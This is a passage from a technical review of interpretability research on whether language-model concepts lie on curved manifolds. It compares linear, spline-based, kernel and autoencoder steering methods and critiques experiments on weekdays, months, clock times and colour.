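Applying W to new examples gives a score called stress, the squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared target distances. The best candidate is the one with the lowest stress, but scores are often so close that Tiblias and colleagues also use significance tests.

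They applied the method to questions about dates, times of day, durations, historical events and how often things happen. The best shape was a circle, a line or a set of clusters, depending on the concept. This shape was largely consistent across models, but it changed with the question asked, even when the facts were the same. Adding noise to the subspaces they found made answers worse, while adding the same noise to random subspaces had little effect.

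Low stress shows that some projection of the activations has the candidate shape, but the whole feature may have a different one. For example, if numbers lie on a helix with several circles, one projection gives a line and another gives a circle of period 10, so the line and the circle could both have low stress.

Modell's Manifold Probe doesn't need a list of candidate shapes. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe also learns the target, by choosing a smooth function f of the year, weights w and a constant b to minimise

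the sum over examples of (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in f. It requires f to have variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression then finds the direction u for each f, and together these give φ(z). The result is close to a separate class mean for each year, smoothed across neighbouring years and measured from the overall mean.

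Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the names of about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the release year, which an ordinary probe would also find. The probe also found several other functions, and combinations of them roughly separated the decades. For about 17,400 places in the United States, combinations of the learned functions picked out many individual states.

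He then steered the model towards each year z by adding 100φ(z) to the activation at the end of a work's title. This had some success in shifting the release year the model gave, mostly in layers up to about 15. Because φ(z) is already at its natural size, multiplying it by 100 puts the activation far from the curve. He also didn't compare this with steering along a straight line, so the experiment shows that these directions affect the answer but not that the bends in the curve matter.

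*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) raises a related objection to steering experiments, including those of Modell and of Sarfati and colleagues. Steering along a fitted curve can show that the model uses the curve, but it doesn't compare that shape with others. The paper instead compares the statistical support for named shapes, then intervenes on the one it selects.

The Manifold Probe also assumes that a concept's contribution is added to the rest of the activation. Sarfati and colleagues tested this assumption for the mean (μ) and spread (σ) of a distribution. They fitted one curve through the class means for different values of μ and another through those for different values of σ, then added the displacements along the two curves to predict the class means for other combinations of μ and σ. The predictions clearly missed the real class means. For these two concepts, the curve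 for one seems to depend on the value of the other, so a curve for μ fitted at σ = 100 may be wrong at σ = 50.

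## Steering along a fitted curve instead of a straight line

Sarfati and colleagues steered along a smooth curve through class means to keep a model's predictions from becoming too wide. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a wider range of concepts and named it manifold steering. The method still averages the examples of each value, such as all the prompts whose answer is Wednesday. But it avoids averaging across values, which linear steering does when it passes through the midpoint of Monday and Thursday.

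Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The method has five steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32, and reduce it to its first 64 principal components.
2. Group the prompts by correct answer and average each group. This gives one class mean per value.
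3. Fit a spline s, made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every class mean. For weekdays and months the curve closes into a loop.
4. Find the coordinates u₀ and u₁ of the first and last values on the spline, and take the point s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁) for a fraction t of the way between them.
5. Replace the activation's 64 components with this point, keep the rest of the activation, and run the remaining layers.

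Linear steering instead follows the straight line (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, where h₀ and h₁ are the class means for the first and last values. The line and the fitted curve differ only between their shared endpoints.

Fitting the spline requires an order for the values. Wurgaft and colleagues numbered the letters and ages in their usual order. For weekdays and months, they took the order from the activations, using each mean's angle in the plane of the first two principal components.

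The comparison has one flaw. Linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 components. This should make no difference for weekdays and letters, because those tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts. Their activations can vary in at most 48 dimensions, so the 64 components capture all the differences between them. It could matter for months and ages, which have more prompts.

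### How the outputs change along each path

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one value of a concept to another in 50 steps, on 16 prompts, and averaged the model's output probabilities at each step. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the concept had more probability than any single value. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the work, gives a weekday example in which linear steering makes the model predict tokens that are not days.

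To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers averaged the model's unsteered output distributions for each answer and fitted a second spline through these averages. They defined the distance between two distributions p and q as

−log(the sum over i of √(pᵢqᵢ))

The sum is the overlap between the distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outcomes in common. The table gives the distance from the steered output to the nearest point on the output curve, totaled over all 50 steps. The last two columns convert the average distance per step back into an overlap.

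| Task | Values | Prompts per value | Distance, spline | Distance, straight line | Overlap, spline | Overlap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 12 | 7 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 24 | 2 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 91 | about 10 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On average, outputs along the straight line were 2.8 times as far from the output curve as those along the fitted curve. For weekdays and months, however, even the straight line's outputs stayed close to the output curve over most of the path, and they may have moved away from it only in the middle. If five of the 50 steps accounted for the whole weekday total of 0.93, the overlap at those steps would be about 0.83.

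The measure penalises unnatural mixtures of answers but not jumps between answers. If the output switched instantly from Monday to Friday, the distance would stay at zero, because both answers lie on the output curve. The jumps in probability are therefore separate evidence for manifold steering.

Some of the spline's advantage is built in, as in the experiment of Sarfati and colleagues, because the spline passes through the class means of the intermediate values. A path of straight segments joining neighbouring means would share this advantage, so comparing it with the spline would show whether the curvature between means matters. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the spline only with a single straight line.

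The choice between a straight and a curved path matters when the goal is to adjust a value gradually or stop partway. Changing Monday all the way to Thursday has the same result on either path, because both end at the same class mean.

### Distances along the curves

If the two curves reflect the same structure, values far apart along one should be far apart along the other. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by correlating distances along the two curves. They also ran the steering experiment in reverse, starting from a path along the output curve and searching for activations that produce it. The R² columns show how closely these activations and a straight line each follow the spline.

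| Task | Correlation with output curve, along spline | Correlation with output curve, straight line | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. If the 91 class means for ages were random points in a high-dimensional space, they would all be about equally far apart, so distance along a curve that visited them in order would be almost proportional to the number of steps. The same would be true of a curve through 91 unrelated output distributions, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. The results for weekdays and months are better evidence because the researchers didn't supply the order.

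The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The search started with the straight line and adjusted it within the first 32 principal components until the outputs at 20 points along the path matched the target. In every task, the path bent towards the spline, although the target outputs did not specify the spline's shape.

The match was only partial, especially for ages. The R² also excludes any part of the path outside the few directions in which the spline extends. For every task except weekdays, the researchers had to penalize unusual activation lengths, because the search could otherwise drift towards very long activations that still produced the right outputs. So an activation can produce a natural output without lying near the activation manifold.

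### Surfaces and video

Some concepts need more than one coordinate. In one experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. Earlier work had found that as a model reads such a walk, its activations for the words come to reflect the grid. The researchers averaged the activations for each square and fitted a smooth surface through the 25 means, using the grid positions as coordinates.

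Steering along one coordinate moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moved them sideways with little vertical movement. Linear steering again produced jumps. Results were similar on a 9 × 9 cylinder. Because the nouns were assigned arbitrarily, the model could not have learned these arrangements from how often the words occur together in its training data.

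A second coordinate also appeared in the weekday task when the team used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and added up to 20 days. They grouped the prompts by both the answer and the number of days added. The groups formed a series of circles along a bent cylinder, and the model was less certain when more days were added. A single mean for Wednesday would average across these circles and lose the information about certainty.

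The researchers also trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. They fitted a spline through the average activations for different car positions, then steered from position −0.4 to 0.4. The predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when they steered along the spline, but with a straight line the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous before it jumped to the end.

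The frames are the best evidence in this experiment. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers didn't use the frames as the outputs in this calculation. They computed the outputs from each activation's distance to points on the fitted spline, which almost guaranteed a close match.

### Three definitions of the shortest path

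Linear and manifold steering can both be described as taking the shortest path, under different definitions of length. A metric G assigns a length to a small step d from an activation h:

length = √(dᵀG(h)d)

The length of a path is the sum over its steps. Wurgaft and colleagues define three metrics:

| Metric | G(h) | Which steps are long |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | All steps have their ordinary length |
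| Density-based | I / (αp(h) + β) | Steps where natural activations are rare |
| Pulled back from outputs | JᵀgJ + εI | Steps that change the output a lot |

Here I is the identity matrix, p(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations, and α, β and ε are positive constants. J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the activation, and g measures distance between outputs.

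The shortest path between two points is a straight line under the flat metric, but it can be a curve under the density-based metric. For two opposite points on a ring, the arc is ordinarily π/2 (about 1.57) times as long as the straight line. If the density-based metric makes every step off the ring k times as long as the same step along it, the arc becomes the shorter path whenever k is greater than π/2. Manifold steering approximates such a path with a spline, without estimating the density.

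The pulled-back metric depends on which outputs count as natural. Suppose the model gives Monday almost all the probability at one end of the path and Thursday almost all of it at the other. If any distribution is allowed in between, the shortest path shifts probability directly from Monday to Thursday and never favours Tuesday or Wednesday. It passes through those days only if it has to follow the output curve, as Wurgaft and colleagues require.

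### Curveball steering

Manifold steering needs a concept with several ordered values, but many steering concepts, such as power-seeking, have only positive and negative examples. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, bend the path for such concepts by taking the difference in means in a different space. They use kernel principal component analysis, which finds principal components after adding products of the activation's coordinates. Their kernel is

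k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

where γ is a constant. For p = 2 and an activation with two coordinates, this equals the ordinary dot product after replacing (x₁, x₂) with

(x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂, √(2γ) x₁, √(2γ) x₂, γ)

The method averages each class in the reduced version of this space and moves the current activation along the difference between the two averages. It then maps the result back to an ordinary activation. This mapping is approximate, so the method also measures what the original activation loses when it is mapped into the reduced space and back, and adds that part to the result.

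The squared coordinates can distinguish classes that have the same mean in the original space. For a ring of positive examples around a tight cluster of negative ones, the difference in means is zero in the original space. But the average of x₁² is ½ on the ring and close to 0 in the cluster, so the classes have different means in the new space. Mapping back to the original space is still a problem, because every point on the ring is an equally good destination for an activation at the centre.

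Raval and colleagues compared the method with ordinary differences in means in two small models. For the first four concepts, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in percentage points. For the other four, it gives the increase in a language model's score for the trait, out of 100.

| Concept | Llama 1B, Curveball | Llama 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
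|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended traits, it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one. Linear steering had very small effects in Phi, which suggests that the linear vectors may have been too weak. A step of a given size in the kernel space can also become a larger or smaller step in the activations, so the methods may differ in strength as well as direction.

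To show that activation space is curved, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress the activations for four concepts. For 500 random pairs of compressed points per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path, under a metric learned from the autoencoders, by the straight-line distance. Many of the ratios were far from 1, which they treat as evidence of curvature, and the distribution of ratios differed between concepts.

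A flat space can also give ratios far from 1. The learned metric measures distance between the activations that the decoder rebuilds from compressed points. If the decoder only multiplied those points by 3, every ratio would be 3 even though the space is flat. The metric also adds length wherever the autoencoders' outputs differ. Unless the researchers corrected for scale, the ratios don't establish how curved the activations are.

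Another test used artificial data on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, for κ from 0.1 to 20. Curveball moved points closer to the target mean than linear steering did, or about as close, in 72.9% of the settings, and its advantage grew with curvature. But a larger κ also makes the sphere smaller, and the test used the same steering strengths, up to 20, for every κ. At κ = 20 the radius is only 0.5, so linear steering probably fails partly because its steps are far too large for the sphere.

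### Learning the geometry from outputs

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, wanted to avoid labelling each prompt and choosing an order for the values. They trained an autoencoder on all 4,096 coordinates of activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its encoder φ turns an activation into a short vector, with the goal that

‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ ≈ (1/√2)‖√pᵢ − √pⱼ‖

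where pᵢ and pⱼ are the model's output distributions for the two prompts. The right-hand side is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Training needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days, but not the answer to each prompt. The method then searches for the shortest path under the metric that the encoder defines. In the tests, the paths still ran between class means, so the researchers used labels to choose the ends.

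The table gives the distance from natural outputs and the probability of the target answer at the end of the path. The distance is on a different scale from that of Wurgaft and colleagues. The linear and spline paths have the same target probability because they end at the same point.

| Task | Distance, straight line | Distance, spline | Distance, autoencoder | Target probability, straight line or spline | Target probability, autoencoder |
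|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The autoencoder's paths were 12 times closer to natural outputs for weekdays and 2.4 times closer for months, but further away for letters and ages. They also gave the target answer a higher probability in every task, probably because the autoencoder method replaces the whole activation, while the other two methods replace only 64 principal components. The shape of the path can't explain the higher probability, because all three methods aim for the same class mean.

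The same difference could explain much of the improvement for weekdays and months. When Oozeer and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 64 components instead, all 15 versions for weekdays and all seven for months performed almost exactly like the straight line. The researchers did not test a straight line that replaces the whole activation, which would be the most useful control.

For the weekday concepts, they also computed the pulled-back metric directly from the model's last layers. On average, the resulting paths differed from the autoencoder's by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. They conclude that the autoencoder is a good substitute for the exact metric. However, both searches start from a straight line, so the paths could also agree because neither moved far from it.

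When the concept is age, the autoencoder's paths seem close to a direct mixture of the first and last outputs. In Hellinger distance, a mixture path between two distributions that don't overlap has length π/(2√2), or about 1.11. The autoencoder's paths averaged 1.095 in length and visited only 14% of the ages in between. The spline's paths averaged 8.135 and visited 95%. A path that passes through many distinct answers has to be long, though Oozeer and colleagues interpret the spline's length as overshooting.

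The results of Oozeer and colleagues also raise doubts about manifold steering, since the spline was barely better than the straight line for weekdays and slightly worse for months and ages. But this was a weak test for weekdays, because neither path steered the model well. At the end of the path, the target day had a probability of only 4.9%, and at more than 95% of the steps the most likely token was not a day. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 versions of each weekday question, so their 64 components had to capture differences in wording as well as in the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 prompts, so the components could capture all the variation.

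### Requirements and limits

The three methods need different data:

| | Manifold steering | Curveball steering | Autoencoder steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The value for every example | Positive or negative | A list of possible answers, plus labelled ends |
| Order of values | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Examples used | 48 to 909 prompts per task | 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per concept | About 1,000 prompts per task |
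| Layers tested | 28 of Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of Llama 1B, 22 of Phi-3.5-mini | 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

Manifold steering can use so few examples because its prompts follow a fixed template. Two prompts per letter would probably not give a reliable mean in ordinary text, where examples differ in many more ways. Curveball steering takes extra time for every token because it maps each activation into the kernel space and back. The autoencoder results come from a single training run per task.

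The naturalness measure limits what the experiments can show about manifold steering and autoencoder steering. Researchers fit the output curve to the model's own average answers, so a low distance from the curve means a steered output resembles the model's usual outputs, which may be wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues group prompts by the correct answer even when the model gets it wrong, so the average output for Wednesday can include outputs from prompts where the model predicted Tuesday.

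Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks are also unusually easy to measure, because the values are known in advance and the model gives one of them as its next token. For a concept such as refusal or flattery, a researcher would have to decide what the intermediate values are and recognise them across a whole response. They acknowledge that they have not tested such concepts. Curveball steering has had mixed results on similar ones.

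The choice of layer also matters. Llama has converted its sums back into months by layer 28, but at layer 18 a spline through one mean per answer would pass through averages of different totals, such as 3 and 15, both of which mean March. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so it is less surprising that the activations and outputs have similar shapes there. At early layers, outputs can change in steps even when the activation moves smoothly.

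## Whether positions between two days mean anything

Manifold steering treats every point on a fitted curve as a possible value of the concept. For the days of the week, researchers measure only seven of those points, the class means, and the spline interpolates the rest. The means don't determine the path between them, because a curve that left the plane of the ring after each day and returned at the next would fit them just as well.

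A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could represent midnight, doubt about which of the two days is meant, or nothing. To show that it has a meaning, a researcher needs inputs that produce activations there and evidence that later layers treat those activations as intermediate values.

Engels and colleagues looked for inputs that would fall between two days because the days on their circles sat in tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon. They ran Mistral 7B on phrases that combined "very early" or "very late" with each day, and plotted the layer-30 activations in the same plane as the day names alone. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times where they belong on the circle.

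This evidence consists of plots, which don't show whether words unrelated to time would move the activations as far, or whether the shifts affect the model's output. The interventions on Mistral's circle can't settle this either, because they covered 100 angles but recorded only the highest-scoring answer, which had to be one of the seven days.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, published in October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim investigated both questions, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

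### Steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations at the day's name over 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then fitted a closed spline σ through the seven means. To move a sentence about day s to position u on the ring, they replaced its activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − cₛ

where cₛ is the class mean for day s. If u is another day, this is ordinary steering with a difference in means.

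They moved around the ring in equal increments at layer 2 and measured the model's output at the end of the sentence. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, it changed smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues had also steered at layer 28, which would explain why they saw probability shift smoothly between neighbouring days. On the same kind of arithmetic question, moving the starting day at layer 2 again made the output change in steps.

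Steps in the output probabilities would be weak evidence on their own, because converting logits to probabilities can create them. Suppose Tuesday's logit minus Monday's rises steadily from −6 to 6 along the arc. Tuesday's probability is then 0.05 a quarter of the way along and 0.95 three-quarters of the way. However, the activations inside the model also moved in steps, and these steps became more pronounced in later layers. The network therefore produces at least some of the effect before the final conversion.

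To map this sensitivity, the researchers computed the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which the layer-28 activation changes with the layer-2 activation. They summarised it by its Frobenius norm ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a small step of length ε in a random direction, the average squared response is

ε²‖J‖² / d

where d is the number of dimensions, so the norm measures sensitivity averaged over all directions. They computed it at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and each area of low sensitivity extended outwards past the ring, like a spoke.

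The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for points on the ring.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL | Llama, arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 | 3.56 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Random, perpendicular to the space of the seven means | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
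| Average over all directions | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

In the first row, later layers in Llama and Mistral come close to rounding a position to the nearest day. The other rows help test whether natural activations avoid the arcs between days. Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes in most directions have little effect. If natural activations do avoid the arcs, a point on an arc should be more sensitive in most directions, not just along the ring. This extra sensitivity is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

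Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows exactly what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Shinkle and Heimersheim showed that plateaus become flatter with each additional layer, so steering at layer 2 would probably look more step-like than steering at layer 28, whatever the ring represents. However, Janiak and colleagues saw steady change, without a jump, between similar prompts. Two sentences that differ only in the day are very similar, so we would not expect steps between them from plateaus alone.

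The vocabulary could also cause the steps, because it has a token for each day and none for the points between them. The researchers chose their templates partly to reduce this problem. At the end of these sentences, the seven day names together get only 2.1% of the next-token probability, compared with 73.9% in the arithmetic questions. Steering still changed the day names' logits considerably. When the researchers excluded these names from the output, the overall effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same seven peaks, so the day names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

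The spline may also take the wrong path between days, and a different curve might have lower sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues accept this, but point out that it would also be a problem for manifold steering, which uses the same spline.

If later layers round positions to the nearest day, steering an early layer along the curve from Monday to Thursday switches the model to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along a straight line may not preserve that order. Even on the curve, stopping between Monday and Tuesday would produce one of those two days rather than a value between them.

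### Clock times

If the angle encoded time continuously, each of the week's 168 hours would take up about 2.1 degrees. An activation for 11 pm on Monday would then lie about 24 degrees past the one for noon that day.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock times for each day, and recorded the activation at the day's name. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as in Mistral. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of about the same size.

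Llama represents the time at this token, but mostly outside the plane of the ring. The first principal component explained 19.5% of the variance, almost all of it due to clock time. The next two together explained 25% and mainly encoded the day. The main axis for time was at 88 degrees to their plane. The activations are therefore arranged more like a cylinder than a ring, where the angle gives the day and the position along the length roughly gives the time.

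A small shift could still matter if later layers use it. To test this, the researchers took 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the average hour that the model predicted across 625 ways of writing a time. They then moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the ring encoded time, half a day's distance would correspond to 12 hours.

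| Direction of steering | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |
| Random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |

The off-ring direction was the average difference between late and early phrases, minus its part along the ring. The researchers scaled it and the random direction to match the length of the move along the ring. A move of that length can therefore change the prediction by more than an hour, but moving along the ring changes it by about a minute.

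This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it doesn't depend on what low sensitivity means. But it comes from Llama, and Engels and colleagues observed their shifts in Mistral. The shifts could be larger in Mistral, or its later layers could make some use of them.

### Prompts split between two days

A position between two days might instead represent doubt. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They used five levels of confidence, from "always" on the first day and "never" on the second to the reverse. They combined these with all 21 pairs of days, in both orders, and 32 endings to make 6,720 prompts. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the final full stop and measured its angle and its distance from the ring's centre, on a scale where the ring has radius 1.

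Doubt between two days moved the activations towards the centre, but they stayed near one day's spoke or the other's. If positions along the arc represented doubt, evenly split prompts would have produced activations halfway between the two days. The average radius was 21% to 27% smaller for evenly split prompts than for fully confident ones. For days two steps apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The angle to the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of the gap between neighbouring days.

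Averaging all the evenly split prompts together would hide this. For a simplified example, take prompts split between Monday and Wednesday. Suppose half of their activations lie exactly on Monday's spoke and half exactly on Wednesday's, all at radius 0.43. The spokes are about 103 degrees apart, so the mean has radius

0.43 × cos(51.4°) ≈ 0.27

and points exactly towards Tuesday, a day that none of the prompts mentions. It is 0.34 ring radii away from both groups, and no activation lies there. A researcher who saw only this mean might conclude that the model represents doubt between Monday and Wednesday as a weak form of Tuesday.

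Means can also make a switch look gradual. When the prompts favour Wednesday more strongly, more of the activations lie near Wednesday's spoke. If their share rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, the mean moves in a straight line from Monday's side to Wednesday's, although each activation is near one spoke or the other. Plotting one mean for each level of confidence would therefore suggest a continuous path that the activations don't follow. Gupta and colleagues avoided this error by analysing the two groups separately.

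Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. Activations were closer to the centre with the numerical versions. The groups for neighbouring days overlapped too much to separate cleanly. At 0.43 of the ring's radius, neighbouring spokes are only about 0.37 ring radii apart. The test is therefore least conclusive for the gaps between neighbouring days, which the spline fills.

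The full stop is also an awkward place to look for the ring, because the researchers found that in web text the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name. But they had little choice but to look there, because at the name itself the model has just read one particular day, which would pull the activation towards that day.

### Days in ordinary text

The gaps might represent something other than time or doubt. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and studied the remaining 32,799, again at layer 28.

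At first, activations appeared to fill the gaps between days. Activations for the same day had a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii from their mean, while the means of neighbouring days were only 0.90 ring radii apart. This could happen if the preceding text moved each activation around the ring, or if it shifted the whole ring sideways, so that a Monday in one context landed where there was a gap in another.

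To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. They then subtracted from each version the mean of all seven, which reflects the context but not the day. The spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, so about 87% of the squared spread came from shifts that all seven days shared. The remaining positions formed seven separate clusters in nearly the same orientation for every text.

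Ordinary mean-centring could not have revealed this, because it subtracts one overall mean and the offset differs between texts. Without the matched versions, a plot of natural activations would have looked like evidence for a continuous ring.

The test favours discrete clusters because every excerpt ended in a day's name, so the model's input at that position was always one of seven words. Other words might lie between the days. The best candidate so far is "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. But according to the theory of Karkada and colleagues, "weekend" could be there simply because it often appears near both words, whether or not the model uses the position.

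### What colour would test

Days are an unusually easy case for finding discrete states, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work.

A continuous concept such as hue has real inputs for the values between any two class means. A researcher could leave out the hues between orange and yellow, fit a curve through the activations for the rest, and check whether the model's activations for the missing hues lie on the interpolated part. Steering along the curve at an early layer would show whether the output changes steadily or jumps at the boundaries between colour names.

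Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. The mean of a list of numbers is also continuous, and Sarfati and colleagues steered a model's prediction of it to intermediate values along a curve. But they steered it at the last layer, where a smooth change is expected.

To study colour, Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 prompts that each contained a hex code, the six characters that specify a colour on a web page. At layer 19 the activations formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. They divided the hues into ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and steered along straight lines between neighbouring averages. The probabilities of colour words changed smoothly. But steering between days at the same layer also gave smooth changes, so smooth changes don't show whether a concept is continuous or discrete.

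Images give more detail about the hues between named colours. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept both images and text. For each of 100 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel, they averaged the activations for images of shapes in that hue. The averages formed a continuous closed curve, but the hues that people call "green" were bunched together. The models may therefore represent colour continuously and still partly sort it into categories, so a good test would have to measure how unevenly the hues are spaced along the curve.

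The unevenness seems to be related to the models' behaviour. In one task, the models chose which of several colours was most similar to a target. Savietto and colleagues measured how far the chosen colour stood out from the alternatives in its similarity to the target. When they calculated similarity from the averaged activations, this measure correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84. When they used distance on the colour wheel, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.66.

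These activations came from the part of each model that processes the image before the language model runs. The input to that part varies continuously with pixel colour, so a continuous curve is not surprising. Later layers could still round each hue to the nearest colour name, as Llama's later layers appear to do with positions between days.

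## Concepts whose examples form several clusters

Averaging is riskier when several clusters share one label. The examples of "true statement" or "humorous answer" could form two or three groups, which a single class mean would hide. The days of the week form seven clusters, but each cluster has its own name, so a researcher can compute a separate mean for each day.

Suppose half the positive examples lie around (3, 1) and half around (−3, 1), while an equal number of negative examples lie around (0, 0). Within each group, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The horizontal positions of the two positive groups cancel, so the difference in means is (0, 1). Adding it to a negative example at (0, 0) moves the example to (0, 1), which is 3 from the centre of each positive group, only slightly closer than the original distance of 3.16.

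The same vector is a poor classifier. A threshold at a height of 0.5, halfway between the two means, is half a standard deviation from each, so it classifies about 69% of examples correctly. The best straight boundary, which separates a single positive group from everything else, reaches only 71%. Assigning each example to the nearest of the three centroids gets about 91%.

As on the ring, the average of two unit vectors at an angle t has length cos(t/2), and its cosine with each vector is also cos(t/2). This value is 0.71 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

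When the groups differ in size, the average is closer to the larger group's direction. If 80% of examples point in one direction and 20% in a perpendicular one, the average has a cosine of 0.97 with the larger group's direction and 0.24 with the smaller group's. If the directions are opposite and the split is 60 to 40, the average has length 0.2 and points opposite to 40% of the examples.

A concept's examples can form several clusters because the concept has real subtypes, because a second variable flips or shifts its encoding, or because some of the example pairs are faulty. The remedy depends on the cause. Subtypes may each need their own mean, a variable that flips the encoding may only require balanced data, and faulty pairs should be removed.

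### Real subtypes

Word senses are the oldest example. Early word embeddings gave each word one vector, so the vector for "magazine" mixed the senses of publication and ammunition store. A multi-prototype model from 2010 clustered each word's contexts and gave each cluster its own vector. According to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), this significantly improved accuracy on word similarity tests, but the results were sensitive to the number of clusters, which researchers had to fix in advance.

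In transformers, a word's activation depends on its context, so different senses can separate without any such step. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that a word's activations form distinct clusters corresponding to its senses. Averaging all of a word's occurrences merges these clusters. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) represented each word both by a single average and by five cluster means, computed from up to 200 occurrences at layer 8. Five clusters had worked best in earlier research.

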